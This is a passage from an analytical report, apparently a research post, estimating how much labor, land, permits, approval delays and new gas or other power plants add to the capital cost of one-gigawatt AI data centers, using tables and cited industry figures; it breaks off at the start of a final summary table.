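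Abilene seems to have used much less construction labor than JLARC's figures would predict. Those figures imply 28,000 workers for at most $4.8 billion of construction a year. At that ratio, a gigawatt costing $38 billion, with 20% of it going to construction, would take about 44,000 worker-years. Even with 9,000 people on site every day for two years, Abilene would have used only about 15,000 worker-years per gigawatt, assuming standard working weeks.

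The Northern Virginia Technology Council's *2022 Virginia Data Center Report* (2022), an industry study, counted 10,230 construction and manufacturing jobs in 2021, less than a third of JLARC's 35,000 for nearly the same period. Growth after 2021 may explain some of the difference. The report's $1.6 billion total for pay and benefits also includes 5,550 people who operate data centers, so it isn't a wage bill for construction alone.

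### From the facility to the whole data center

The table sets the estimates against Epoch's figures of $38 billion per gigawatt in total and $12 billion for the facility.

| Method | Labor, $ billion per GW | Share of facility | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site hours × pay and benefits | 0.6–1.4 | 5–12% | 2–4% |
| Site hours × $147 | 2.5 | 21% | 7% |
| Payroll statistics × construction's share in Virginia | 1.9–2.5 | 16–21% | 5–7% |
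| JLARC's modeled labor income | 3.3 or more | 27% or more | 9% or more |

The labor-hour estimates are the best evidence because they are specific to data centers. The lowest one leaves out the groundworks and the shell, so a fair lower bound for labor's share of the facility's cost is about 10%. The payroll statistics and the $147 rate both suggest about 20% when supervision and overheads are counted as labor.

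The facility is about 32% of a data center's total cost in both Epoch's estimate and Bernstein's latest one. Labor is 10% to 20% of the facility's cost, so it is 3% to 6% of the total. Published estimates of the facility's share range from 16% to 42%, which widens labor's share to between 2% and 8%. Doubling the hourly cost of on-site labor would raise the total cost by 3% to 6% on the main estimate, and by no more than 8% on the widest one.

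### Why "electrical work is 45–70% of the cost" sounds so different

Articles about data center jobs often cite a figure that would make labor's share look many times larger. Classet, which sells hiring software, says the IBEW, the American electricians' union, claims that electrical work accounts for 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget. The Bricks & Bytes Bulletin, a construction newsletter, restates this as "electricians driving 45 to 70% of build cost".

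The original claim of 45% to 70% may well be right, since Turner & Townsend's figure of 48% to 54% for electrical systems falls within that range. But that share includes equipment as well as the labor to connect it, and a construction budget excludes the chips. If the facility is 32% of a data center's total cost, 45% to 70% of the facility's cost is 14% to 22% of the total.

Electricians' pay is a small part of that. At 5,200 to 6,900 hours per megawatt and $84 an hour, electricians cost $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion per gigawatt, which is 4% to 5% of the facility's cost and less than 2% of the data center's. At $147 an hour, they account for 6% to 8% of the facility's cost. The newsletter changed only "electrical work" to "electricians", which made its claim roughly ten times too high.

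### Wage premiums and rising costs

Paoli reports that workers on Skillit earn 32% more on data centers than on other projects, $39.33 an hour compared with $29.80. The annual pay Paoli gives, $81,800 and $62,000, is the hourly rate times 2,080 hours, so the premium leaves out overtime. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, raised wages by 30% to attract workers, according to Bontigui and colleagues.

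If the current labor bill is $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion per gigawatt and already includes a 32% premium, the premium accounts for $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion of it. Without the premium, the data center would cost about 1% to 1.5% less. The upper figure assumes that overheads and profit rise in line with wages, which they may not.

QTS, a large data center operator, thinks the effect is much bigger. It told Bontigui and colleagues that pressure on labor has raised construction costs by 20% to 30% per megawatt. If a facility now costs $12 billion per gigawatt, the increase accounts for $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion of that. This is more than the total pay and benefits of the workers on site, so higher wages alone can't explain it. A tight labor market might also lead to less experienced crews, more rework, longer schedules and higher margins for contractors who can choose their customers.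 Travel allowances and relocation add to the cost too. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, reports that workers are moving from places such as Arizona to Dallas, where the developer DataBank expected to need 4,000 to 5,000 people on a single campus. QTS has a reason to emphasize the problem, since it promotes a modular design that needs less site labor.

Construction costs have also risen quickly for other reasons. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield puts the cost of a new American or Canadian data center, without the chips, at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. That is up 21% since late 2024, while general inflation was about 5%. JLL, another property firm, forecast that the worldwide average would rise only 6% in 2026, to $11.3 million per megawatt, according to Tolomia.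 A 21% increase adds $2.5 billion to the cost of a $12 billion facility and makes the whole data center, including chips, about 7% more expensive.

Higher pay explains only a little of that. Over the past 12 months, national base pay rose 8.3% for entry-level welders and 5.6% for experienced plumbers, according to Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* The planners who schedule the work got the biggest raise, 17.6%. But if labor is 10% to 20% of a facility's cost, a 10% raise for everyone on site would increase that cost by only 1% to 2%.

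Equipment has a larger effect because there is more of it to buy. Cushman & Wakefield found that prices rose 60% for switchgear, 33% for generators and motors, and 32% for cooling equipment between December 2021 and early 2026. Steel pipe and tube, which carries the cooling fluid, cost 11.1% more than a year earlier, according to ConstructConnect's *Data center construction input costs rise significantly*. Iacobacci (2026) finds in *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* that construction costs in the main data center markets are rising about twice as fast as the national average, and attributes this to local competition for workers and materials.

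### Moving the work into factories

Labor's share also depends on where people do the work. In the fully modular hall that Bontigui and colleagues describe, site hours for the fit-out fall from 12,000 to 4,500 per megawatt, and hours for licensed electricians fall by about 85%. Much of that work moves to a factory, and its cost becomes part of the price of equipment.

Moving construction work into a factory saves money because workers get more done per hour and developers pay for fewer weeks of cranes, supervisors and contingency. Wages are about the same, averaging $33 an hour in the factory and $34 on construction sites before overtime and premiums. The facility's cost falls from $14.6 million to $13.5 million per megawatt, or just under 8%. That saving is only about 3% of the cost of a $38 billion data center. Developers care more about the time saved. Bontigui and colleagues estimate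 that full modular construction shortens the building period by about 36%.

Some operators and contractors say that modular equipment has been unreliable and hasn't lived up to its makers' claims. A field crew then has to repair it on site, which can use up the time it saved. Even so, electricians' hours per megawatt depend a good deal on how companies choose to build.

### A comparison with China

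Comparing China with the United States gives a rough idea of how much the price of labor matters. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the cost of building a data center at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt in China and $8 million to $12 million in the United States. At the midpoints, building in China is $4 million per megawatt, or 40%, cheaper. ChinaTalk attributes this to cheaper labor and faster construction.

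Cheaper labor can't account for the whole cost gap between American and Chinese data centers. If American site labor costs $1.2 million to $2.4 million per megawatt, getting it for free would close only 30% to 60% of the gap. ChinaTalk gives no construction wages, but it reports that data center operators earn about $22,000 a year in China and more than $120,000 in the United States. If the same ratio held for builders, and Chinese crews worked the same number of hours, lower pay would save $1.0 million to $2.0 million per megawatt, or a quarter to a half of the gap. Chinese contractors may well use more hours because labor is cheap, which would make the saving smaller.

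Equipment probably explains much of the rest. China makes transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment on a huge scale, and the workers who make them earn less than their American counterparts. Faster construction also reduces interest and site overheads. ChinaTalk warns that costs depend heavily on location and how much backup the customer requires, so the two averages may not describe the same kind of building. Official approvals differ too, but ChinaTalk mainly jokes about their cost to American developers, citing "emotional turmoil".

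The full gap of $4 million per megawatt comes to about $4 billion per gigawatt. If an American developer could build at Chinese prices but still had to buy the same chips, a $38 billion one-gigawatt data center would cost about 11% less.

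## What do land, permits and delay cost?

Land is typically about 2% of the capital cost of an AI data center, and fees and legal work for approvals are probably less than 1%. Waiting for an approval can cost far more. Once the chips are in place, each month a one-gigawatt site stands idle costs its owner roughly $800 million to $900 million. At that rate, a delay of six weeks to three months costs as much as all the site labor.

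### Acres times price

Epoch AI estimates the cost of land by multiplying acres per megawatt by the price per acre. The acres per megawatt come from 18 large data centers with reported acreage and power, and the price is the average that Cushman & Wakefield gave for data center land in October 2024. Dividing the land cost by the total capital cost gives land's share.

Land was cheap for Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana. According to LandGate, a land data company, the original plan was for roughly 2 gigawatts on a 2,250-acre former farm, which is about 1.1 acres per megawatt. Richland Today's *Price tag nearly triples for Meta site* reports that Meta bought 1,420 acres there from the state in September 2025 for $12.5 million, or about $8,800 an acre. At that density and price, the land for a gigawatt costs about $10 million.

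Hyperion may now use less land per megawatt. Its planned capacity has grown to 5 gigawatts, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Meta owned about 2,600 acres by late 2025 and was negotiating for more. If Meta bought no more land, the ratio would fall to about half an acre per megawatt. Giga, which makes prefabricated data centers, uses a similar rule of thumb of at least 50 acres for 100 megawatts.

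Land costs far more in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges* (CoStar News, 2025) reports that Amazon paid $700 million for about 188 acres in Bristow, and that an affiliate of the investor SDC Capital Partners paid $615 million for about 97 acres in Leesburg. An acre in Leesburg therefore cost about 700 times as much as an acre at Hyperion. *Where value is created in data center land* (Mauro, 2026) gives a median price of $2.8 million an acre in Northern Virginia and as little as $28,000 in markets with few data centers.

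The table applies Epoch's method to these prices, using its total cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. The Virginia rows assume half an acre per megawatt because builders have a strong incentive to use less land where it is expensive.

| Location | Price per acre | Acres per GW | Land cost per GW | Share of $38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | $8,800 | 1,100 | $10 million | 0.03% |
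| Cheapest markets | $28,000 | 1,100 | $31 million | 0.1% |
| Northern Virginia, median | $2.8 million | 500 | $1.4 billion | 4% |
| Bristow, Virginia | $3.7 million | 500 | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| Leesburg, Virginia | $6.3 million | 500 | $3.2 billion | 8% |

Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 cost guide puts site acquisition at 7% of the cost of a new data center, excluding chips, as CRE Daily reports. For a $12 billion facility, that is $0.8 billion, or about 2% of the total with chips. This is a reasonable typical figure, though it is much lower for a gigawatt campus on farmland.

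### What a high land price pays for

Raw land accounts for only a small part of the price of an expensive site. The homebuilder that sold the Bristow land to Amazon had assembled a larger tract of 270 acres a few years earlier for $51.3 million, or $190,000 an acre, and sold at about 20 times that price an acre. Between the purchase and the sale, in November 2023, the county rezoned the land for data centers, and the rezoning survived a legal challenge that reached the state's court of appeals. The seller in Leesburg had paid $57 million for land that it sold for $615 million.

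Demand for computing also rose steeply over those years, so the rezoning doesn't explain the whole increase. But other evidence suggests that buyers are mainly paying to avoid a wait. Mauro finds that the best predictor of a site's price is the amount of power a utility has committed to supply, and that land within half a mile of a high-voltage substation sells for about twice as much as comparable land. Prices for land with access to power rose 51% in the main markets, according to CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026).

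In the first quarter of 2026, buyers spent $3.3 billion on just 16 parcels for data centers, an average of over $200 million each, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*. That was 30% of all US spending on development land, up from 19% a year earlier.

Part of the apparent cost of land therefore pays for approvals that someone else has already obtained. At half an acre per megawatt, the rise from $190,000 to $3.7 million an acre in Bristow adds about $1.8 billion per gigawatt, nearly 5% of the total. Permit fees are tiny by comparison.

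### Fees, design and other soft costs

Published cost breakdowns for AI data centers rarely list soft costs separately. In the table, the contingency figure comes from Cushman & Wakefield. The interest figure is a calculation that assumes a builder spends $12 billion evenly over 18 to 24 months, with interest at 10% a year. The other ranges are rules of thumb for large commercial buildings, so they are only a rough guide.

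| Soft cost | Share of facility cost | $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | 4–8% | 0.5–1.0 |
| Permit and impact fees | 0.5–2% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Legal work | 0.5–1% | about 0.1 |
| Insurance | 0.5–1.5% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Contingency | 16% | 1.9 |
| Interest during construction | 8–10% | 0.9–1.2 |

Builders spend most of any contingency they use on extra materials, equipment and labor, so it isn't really a separate input. Excluding contingency, soft costs are $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion per gigawatt, or 4% to 7% of the data center's total cost, and interest makes up nearly half of those soft costs. For a campus that repeats one building eight times, design should cost less than the table shows.

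Local governments charge developers impact fees for the new roads, sewers and other services that a project requires. Developers often negotiate a contribution instead. Meta committed more than $200 million to roads, water systems and other local infrastructure around Hyperion, according to the Office of the Governor of Louisiana's *Landry Says Investment ‘A Game Changer for Our State’*. That is about $0.1 billion per gigawatt for the original 2 gigawatts, which is within the range in the table.

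Fees for grid studies are smaller still. Texas introduced a minimum fee of $100,000 for studying a large connection, along with a requirement to show control of the site. Speculative requests then slowed, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. The fee is enough to discourage someone with no land or customer, but for a real gigawatt project it is less than a thousandth of 1% of the capital cost. (Building the connection costs much more than studying it.)

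### The cost of a month's delay

The cost of a delay depends mostly on how much the builder has already spent when it happens:

Cost per month = K × r / 12 + m

K is the capital committed so far, and r is the yearly cost of capital, or discount rate. Investors earn no return on K while the site is idle. The owner also loses m, the operating margin (revenue minus running costs).

Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $35 billion, as Bernstein estimated in 2025, and the cost of capital is 10% a year. If the builder has spent the full amount, the capital charge is $35 billion × 10% / 12, or about $290 million a month. If the builder has paid for a $12 billion facility but not yet for chips, the charge is $100 million a month. If the builder has spent only $50 million, on land and applications, the charge is about $400,000 a month.

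Lost margin is usually the larger term once the chips have arrived. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt a year. Subtracting the $0.7 billion of running costs in Epoch's model leaves a margin of $780 million to $940 million a month. The capital charge already covers $290 million of this, the return that investors expect. Subtracting that amount to avoid counting it twice gives an m of about $500 million to $650 million.

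Scarce computing power can earn a lot more. Modo Energy finds that disclosed cloud contracts range from $9.7 million per megawatt a year, in IREN's deal with Microsoft, to $20–25 million, in four Nebius deals. That is $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of revenue per gigawatt a month. For large clusters available soon, SemiAnalysis reports prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, or more than $4 billion a month. Such prices are unlikely to last if enough new capacity opens, but they make delay extremely expensive in the meantime.

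These figures help explain why builders try to have chips arrive as late as possible. Chips lose value quickly, even when idle. By Epoch's yearly figures, which include that loss, a gigawatt's IT equipment costs about $520 million a month and its facility $130 million. A builder who waits to buy chips also keeps most of the revenue, because the chips still have their full working life ahead when the site opens. The revenue comes later, and it shrinks only if rental prices fall in the meantime. Waiting may also get the builder a newer generation of chip.

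Pad-mounted transformers take 68 to 113 weeks to arrive and generators take 60 to 100, according to Cushman & Wakefield's guide. Waiting for every permit before ordering them could add a year or more to the schedule, so many developers order early and risk paying for equipment they can't install. Chipmakers also want orders well ahead of delivery. Builders want the most expensive shipment to arrive just as the power and cooling are ready, which is hard to arrange if nobody knows when a utility or a state agency will give its approval.

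### How long approvals and construction take

Getting from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Area Development, citing the property firm CBRE, reports that connecting to the grid now commonly takes two to four years in the main American markets. If the utility needs a new power plant to serve the site, building the plant can take over five years, according to SemiAnalysis.

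Construction is often the shorter part of a project. JLARC found that a single building takes 12 to 18 months in Virginia, and some builders are faster. xAI built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in four months, using truck-mounted gas turbines so that it didn't have to wait for a grid connection. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver 50 megawatts for Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that it took 10 or 11 months, which they still call very fast. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took far longer than putting up the shell. Permits weren't the main problem.

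Published build times can understate how long the whole process takes. Epoch AI tracks large campuses using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures from the first land clearing or construction it can see, or from a start it finds in a permit, to the first sign that the site is running. By default, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. The total leaves out any time spent on rezoning or grid studies before work on the site began.

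Approvals can delay even a well-funded project, such as a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its developers planned to generate their own power with two groups of gas turbines. For each group, they requested a permit to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a stricter review. The state's environment department calculated that one group could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, it ordered a hearing and moved its target date for a decision from April to July.

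Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the site had no pipeline. The state land office had already refused to let one cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

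### The Texas pauses

Texas had been one of the easiest states to build in. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, which serves most of the state. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) says the order amounted to an immediate pause on approvals. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* says ERCOT suspended its first group study of large power users the same day. ERCOT also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on.

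The queue at the time held more than 1,800 requests, about 90% of them for data centers. The requests totaled 474 gigawatts, roughly five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Much of the requested load was speculative. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from the group study.

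On September 21, Abbott extended the freeze by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December. In October, campaigners noticed that the agency was still issuing some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

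The agency started issuing permits again by November 16. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid approvals seems to have continued, since National Law Review found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it by November 28. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. The freeze may continue even after that, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November 3 election and takes office in January, has promised to halt data center projects until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

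The commission's December 17 meeting is about four and a half months after August 3. A finished one-gigawatt site that waited that long for permission to switch on would incur $1.3 billion in capital charges. Including lost margin, the delay would cost $3.5 billion to $4.2 billion, about a tenth of the site's price. A developer with little more than an option on some land would lose almost nothing in interest, but its eventual customers would still get their computing power later.

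### Local bans and moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary legal pause, usually on accepting new applications. Towns, cities and counties passed more than 300 bans and moratoria on data centers between 2023 and the end of June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). By October 7, close to 500 communities had a ban or moratorium, according to *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (KGTV, 2026).

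Some of the restrictions in these tallies don't stop construction. In Indiana, at least 50 of the 92 counties restrict data centers, according to an Indiana University count reported in Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). Of those, 32 have moratoria and four don't permit data centers at all. The other 14 have passed rules that a developer may still be able to meet. Some of the moratoria are short. Steuben County's lasts six months, though Marion County's runs until the end of 2027.

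Restrictions have also reached larger places. Loudoun County, which includes Leesburg, voted in September to pause new data center applications, DCD reported. In July, New York's governor paused environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts and above, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. By the day after the November elections, voters had chosen tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers decided so far that year, according to a Ballotpedia count in Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

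So far, though, these measures have delayed very little construction. SemiAnalysis checked them against its records of individual projects, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes the results. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centers are in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. Those three equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open across the country in 2027. The count leaves out the Texas permit pause.

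Most moratoria have little effect because they don't cancel approvals that a project already has, and many are in places where nobody was about to build. Michigan has 45 of them and almost no planned capacity that they could delay. Developers can also sometimes avoid a moratorium. Brownsville's doesn't apply to SpaceX's planned site because the city removed that land from its limits. But a Pennsylvania township adopted a pause just before the developer NorthPoint filed its application, and the pause pushed local approval into 2027.

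Other trackers have found more disruption. The research firm Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, although it had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, say that Sightline's list gives too much weight to publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers. Their forecast for the data centers that the biggest cloud companies are building themselves in 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending that forecast because it sells it, but its method of checking each site's permits and satellite images is better than relying on announcements.

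Neither source covers capacity after 2027 in much detail. Of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects that year, 22 are already under construction, and most of the rest have financing and site work under way. A moratorium that blocks new applications in 2026 would mainly affect projects that might have opened around 2029 or 2030. Some of those will move to another county, and Archie Hall of *The Economist* guesses that the backlash will change where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. Moving is harder when a moratorium covers a whole state. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis said a strict statewide moratorium, in Texas for example, would worry the firm if it also blocked projects that generate their own power.

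## How much does the power supply add?

A new gas-fired power plant and its lines add roughly $3 billion to $6 billion to the $38 billion capital cost of a one-gigawatt data center, or 8% to 14% of the combined total. Solar with batteries would add more, and nuclear power even more. Data center budgets usually exclude anything beyond the site's own substation, so a utility or power company pays for most of this and recovers the money through electricity bills.

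These figures assume that all of the supply is newly built. A grid with spare capacity can serve a new customer for less, but spare capacity is running out in some places where developers want to build. PJM runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. *Brattle 2025 CONE Report for PJM* (Newell, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) cites PJM's forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts by 2030. In late 2024, PJM's connection queue included only about 6 gigawatts of new gas plants.

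### What a kilowatt of generation costs

Developers price power plants per kilowatt of capacity, and $1,000 per kilowatt equals $1 billion per gigawatt. The usual gas plant for a load that runs day and night is a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another. A simple-cycle plant leaves out the steam stage. It costs less to build but burns about 50% more gas per unit of electricity.

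Cost estimates for combined-cycle plants differ by a factor of almost three. The US Energy Information Administration's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) assumes $1,032 to $1,086 per kilowatt. The investment bank Lazard's survey, *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), gives $1,450 to $2,100, with quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 for projects due after 2028. Haubert's *At the cap, below CONE* (2026) gives figures of up to $3,000.

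Most of the spread seems to come from timing. EIA started from a 2024 engineering study and raised the result by about 20%, while the highest figures are for plants that nobody has started building. Two units at the same Kentucky power station show how fast prices moved. In the utility filings collected in GridLab's *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025), Mill Creek 5, announced in January 2023, costs $1,427 per kilowatt. Mill Creek 6 is almost exactly the same size, but the utility announced it two years later at $2,194, or 54% more. (It also opens four years later, so part of the increase is ordinary inflation.)

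### From kilowatts to a gigawatt of computers

A site with a gigawatt of IT equipment draws about 1.3 gigawatts, but the grid needs more generating capacity than that to supply it, because plants break down and gas supplies can fail in a cold snap. Grid operators allow for this by crediting each type of plant with only part of its capacity. PJM credits combined-cycle gas at 78%, nuclear at 95%, batteries at 55% and solar at 12%, according to Lazard. Supplying the site with combined-cycle gas therefore takes 1.3 / 0.78, or about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity.

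Solar needs a second calculation, because its panels must also produce enough energy over the year. Data centers use 80% to 90% of their peak demand on average, according to *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), so this site would average about 1.1 gigawatts. Solar farms produce 20% to 30% of their rated output on average, so the site needs 3.7 to 5.5 gigawatts of panels. PJM would credit those panels with only 0.4 to 0.7 gigawatts of capacity, and batteries have to make up the rest.

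The table uses Lazard's costs, including its recent quotes for gas. The last column adds each power plant to Epoch's $38 billion data center.

| Supply | Capacity needed | Cost per kW | $ billion per GW of IT | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 1.7 GW | $1,450–2,600 | 2.4–4.3 | 6–10% |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 3.7–5.5 GW solar, 1.2–1.6 GW batteries | Solar $1,250–1,850, batteries $1,080–1,460 | 6–12 | 14–24% |
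| Nuclear | 1.4 GW | $12,300–17,570 | 17–24 | 31–39% |

The nuclear range comes from a single project, the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which are the most recently finished in the United States. EIA assumes a much lower $8,255 per kilowatt for a large new reactor, which would bring the cost down to about $11 billion, still several times the cost of gas. The solar option depends on the grid more than the table shows, since four-hour batteries can't power a data center through a winter night.

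Lines and substations have no standard cost per gigawatt, because their cost depends heavily on distance and on how loaded the existing network is. As a rule of thumb, a high-voltage line costs $3 million to $6 million a mile and a large substation costs $50 million to $150 million. Fifty miles of line and two large substations would cost $250 million to $600 million, or about 1% of the total. This estimate covers only the network beyond the site, because Epoch's facility cost already includes the site's own substation.

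### Inside a gas plant

Newell and colleagues and the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy estimate the cost of each part of a 1,276-megawatt combined-cycle plant opening in PJM's territory in 2028. Their "overnight" cost excludes interest and investors' returns during construction.

| Part of the plant | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines, boilers and other equipment | 718 | 40% |
| Construction labor | 396 | 22% |
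| Engineering, site management and commissioning | 70 | 4% |
| Materials | 102 | 6% |
| Contractor's fee and contingency | 270 | 15% |
| Grid and gas connections | 120 | 7% |
| Land | 3 | 0.2% |
| Other owner's costs | 132 | 7% |
| Total | 1,811 | |

Construction labor is 22% to 27% of the plant's cost across the five areas studied, or 26% to 30% including engineering and site management. That is a larger share than the 10% to 20% for a data center facility, and far larger than the share for a data center including its chips.

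The steam half of the plant accounts for much of the labor, because crews must assemble and weld large boilers and long runs of pipe on site. A simple-cycle plant, which has no steam half, needs half as much construction labor per kilowatt ($152 compared with $305, in 2025 dollars), and labor is 11% to 15% of its cost. At $305 per kilowatt, the 1.7 gigawatts of combined-cycle plant behind a one-gigawatt data center need about $0.5 billion of construction labor. That adds between a fifth and two-fifths to the data center's own labor bill of $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The plant accounts for a much larger share of the electricians, welders and pipefitters than of the spending.

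Turbines have pushed prices up more than labor has, though. In real terms, the cost of turbines for a combined-cycle plant rose 71% between the 2022 and 2025 editions of the study, while construction labor rose 17%. Turbine makers have long order books and can charge for a place in the queue. Two Kentucky utilities paid GE Vernova $25 million to reserve a single turbine, according to GridLab. Prices of manufactured equipment can keep rising for years when factories are slow to expand.

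The plant's land costs almost nothing by comparison, since it needs only 60 acres. Solar needs far more land. At a rule of thumb of five to ten acres per megawatt, the panels in the earlier table would cover 18,000 to 55,000 acres, at least 16 times as much land per gigawatt as Meta's original plan for Hyperion. Buying that land would cost $160 million to $480 million, even at Hyperion's farmland price.

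Emission credits, which new plants in areas with poor air have to buy to offset their pollution, also add very little. Newell and colleagues budget $2.2 million for them. But they expect the project to take 50 months from the start of development, 18 months longer than in their 2022 study. Interest and investors' returns over that time raise the cost from $1,419 to $1,806 per kilowatt, an increase about equal to the cost of all the construction labor. They attribute the extra 18 months mainly to scarce equipment rather than permits.

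### Buying from the grid

A grid-connected data center pays for generation and lines over many years through its electricity tariff. Bertolacini and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in Virginia under a new tariff from the utility Dominion. They assumed the grid had no spare capacity, so the utility had to add generation and transmission. In their model, serving the data center over the life of the assets costs $799 million in today's money and brings in $836 million, leaving $37 million towards the utility's other costs.

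If the new supply comes from more expensive resources, the cost rises to $927 million and other customers would have to cover a $92 million shortfall. With cheaper resources, it falls to $670 million. CloudHQ, a data center company with an interest in the result, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The study's figures are lifetime costs that include fuel, so they can't be added to the capital costs above.

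The utility must approve the data center's connection, and it also needs approvals of its own for whatever it has to build. In many states, regulators must certify that a new power plant or line is necessary, and a line needs rights of way across every property on its route. None of these approvals appears in the data center's budget, but any of them can delay its opening.

### Generating power on site

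Developers increasingly plan to build their own gas plants. The research firm Cleanview counts about 60 planned data centers with 97 gigawatts of on-site generation, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). Only about 2 gigawatts are running, most of it at xAI's sites. Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026) reports that Global Energy Monitor counts 189 gigawatts of planned gas plants for data centers, almost double its total six months earlier. Jenny Martos, Global Energy Monitor's project manager, says it is nearly impossible to guess which proposals are real.

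An isolated site needs its own reserve capacity. Two combined-cycle units of the size Newell and colleagues describe could only just supply 1.3 gigawatts, so the developer would need a third in case one failed. At Lazard's prices, the three would cost $2.8 billion to $5.0 billion, about 15% more than the site's share of a large grid would cost. The gas supply adds to this if the nearest big pipeline is far away. Newell and colleagues assume five miles of pipe at $9.7 million a mile, and at that rate 50 miles would cost nearly $0.5 billion. Craighill (2026), in *Why the true cost of new gas plants is much higher*, argues that regulators often overlook pipeline, fuel and storage costs, which can add about 30% to a project.

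Many developers choose smaller turbines or piston engines because they can get them sooner. Engines make up 45 of the 189 gigawatts in Global Energy Monitor's count, more than triple the figure six months earlier. EIA estimates that small turbines derived from jet engines cost $2,275 per kilowatt, about twice as much as combined-cycle plants, and use 52% more fuel. For this data center, the extra gas would cost about $110 million a year at Lazard's fuel price, far less than the $800 million to $900 million lost for each month a finished site stands idle. The entire combined-cycle plant costs about as much as leaving the site idle for three to five months.

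CRA's *EFLOPS >> MWs* (2025) gives a lower figure. CRA calculates that a big cloud company would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a year sooner, an extra $450 per kilowatt on a plant costing $2,000 per kilowatt. But CRA values the data center at $12 million per megawatt, about what the facility costs without its chips. Including the chips would make an earlier opening worth much more.

A developer that generates power on site avoids the utility's connection study but needs an air permit for the turbines, a construction permit and usually a new gas connection. These approvals can come quickly. A 7.5-gigawatt plant in Texas for Amazon's data centers got its air permits in January 2026, and Amazon received construction permits in early August, AFP reports. On-site generation can also lead to lawsuits. The NAACP, a civil rights group, is suing xAI over turbines in Mississippi that the group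 says are operating unlawfully.

A difficult permit can also change what a developer has to buy, as when Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells in New Mexico. EIA prices fuel cells at $8,287 per kilowatt and a large simple-cycle turbine at $1,158, a difference of about $9 billion for 1.3 gigawatts. EIA's fuel-cell figure is for a 10-megawatt plant, and a bulk buyer would probably pay much less, but any premium would appear in the budget as equipment rather than as a permitting cost.

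### The combined share

With a new gas plant and lines, labor, land and soft costs make up 13% to 20% of the total, compared with 9% to 16% for the data center alone. In the table, labor is assumed to be 22% to 27% of the power plant's overnight cost, and soft costs about 10%, plus financing during construction at the rate Newell and colleagues use. For lines and substations, site labor is assumed to be a third of the cost, and land, design and permits together a sixth. As before, soft costs exclude contingency.

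| $ billion per GW of IT | Data center | Gas plant and lines | Together | Share of total |
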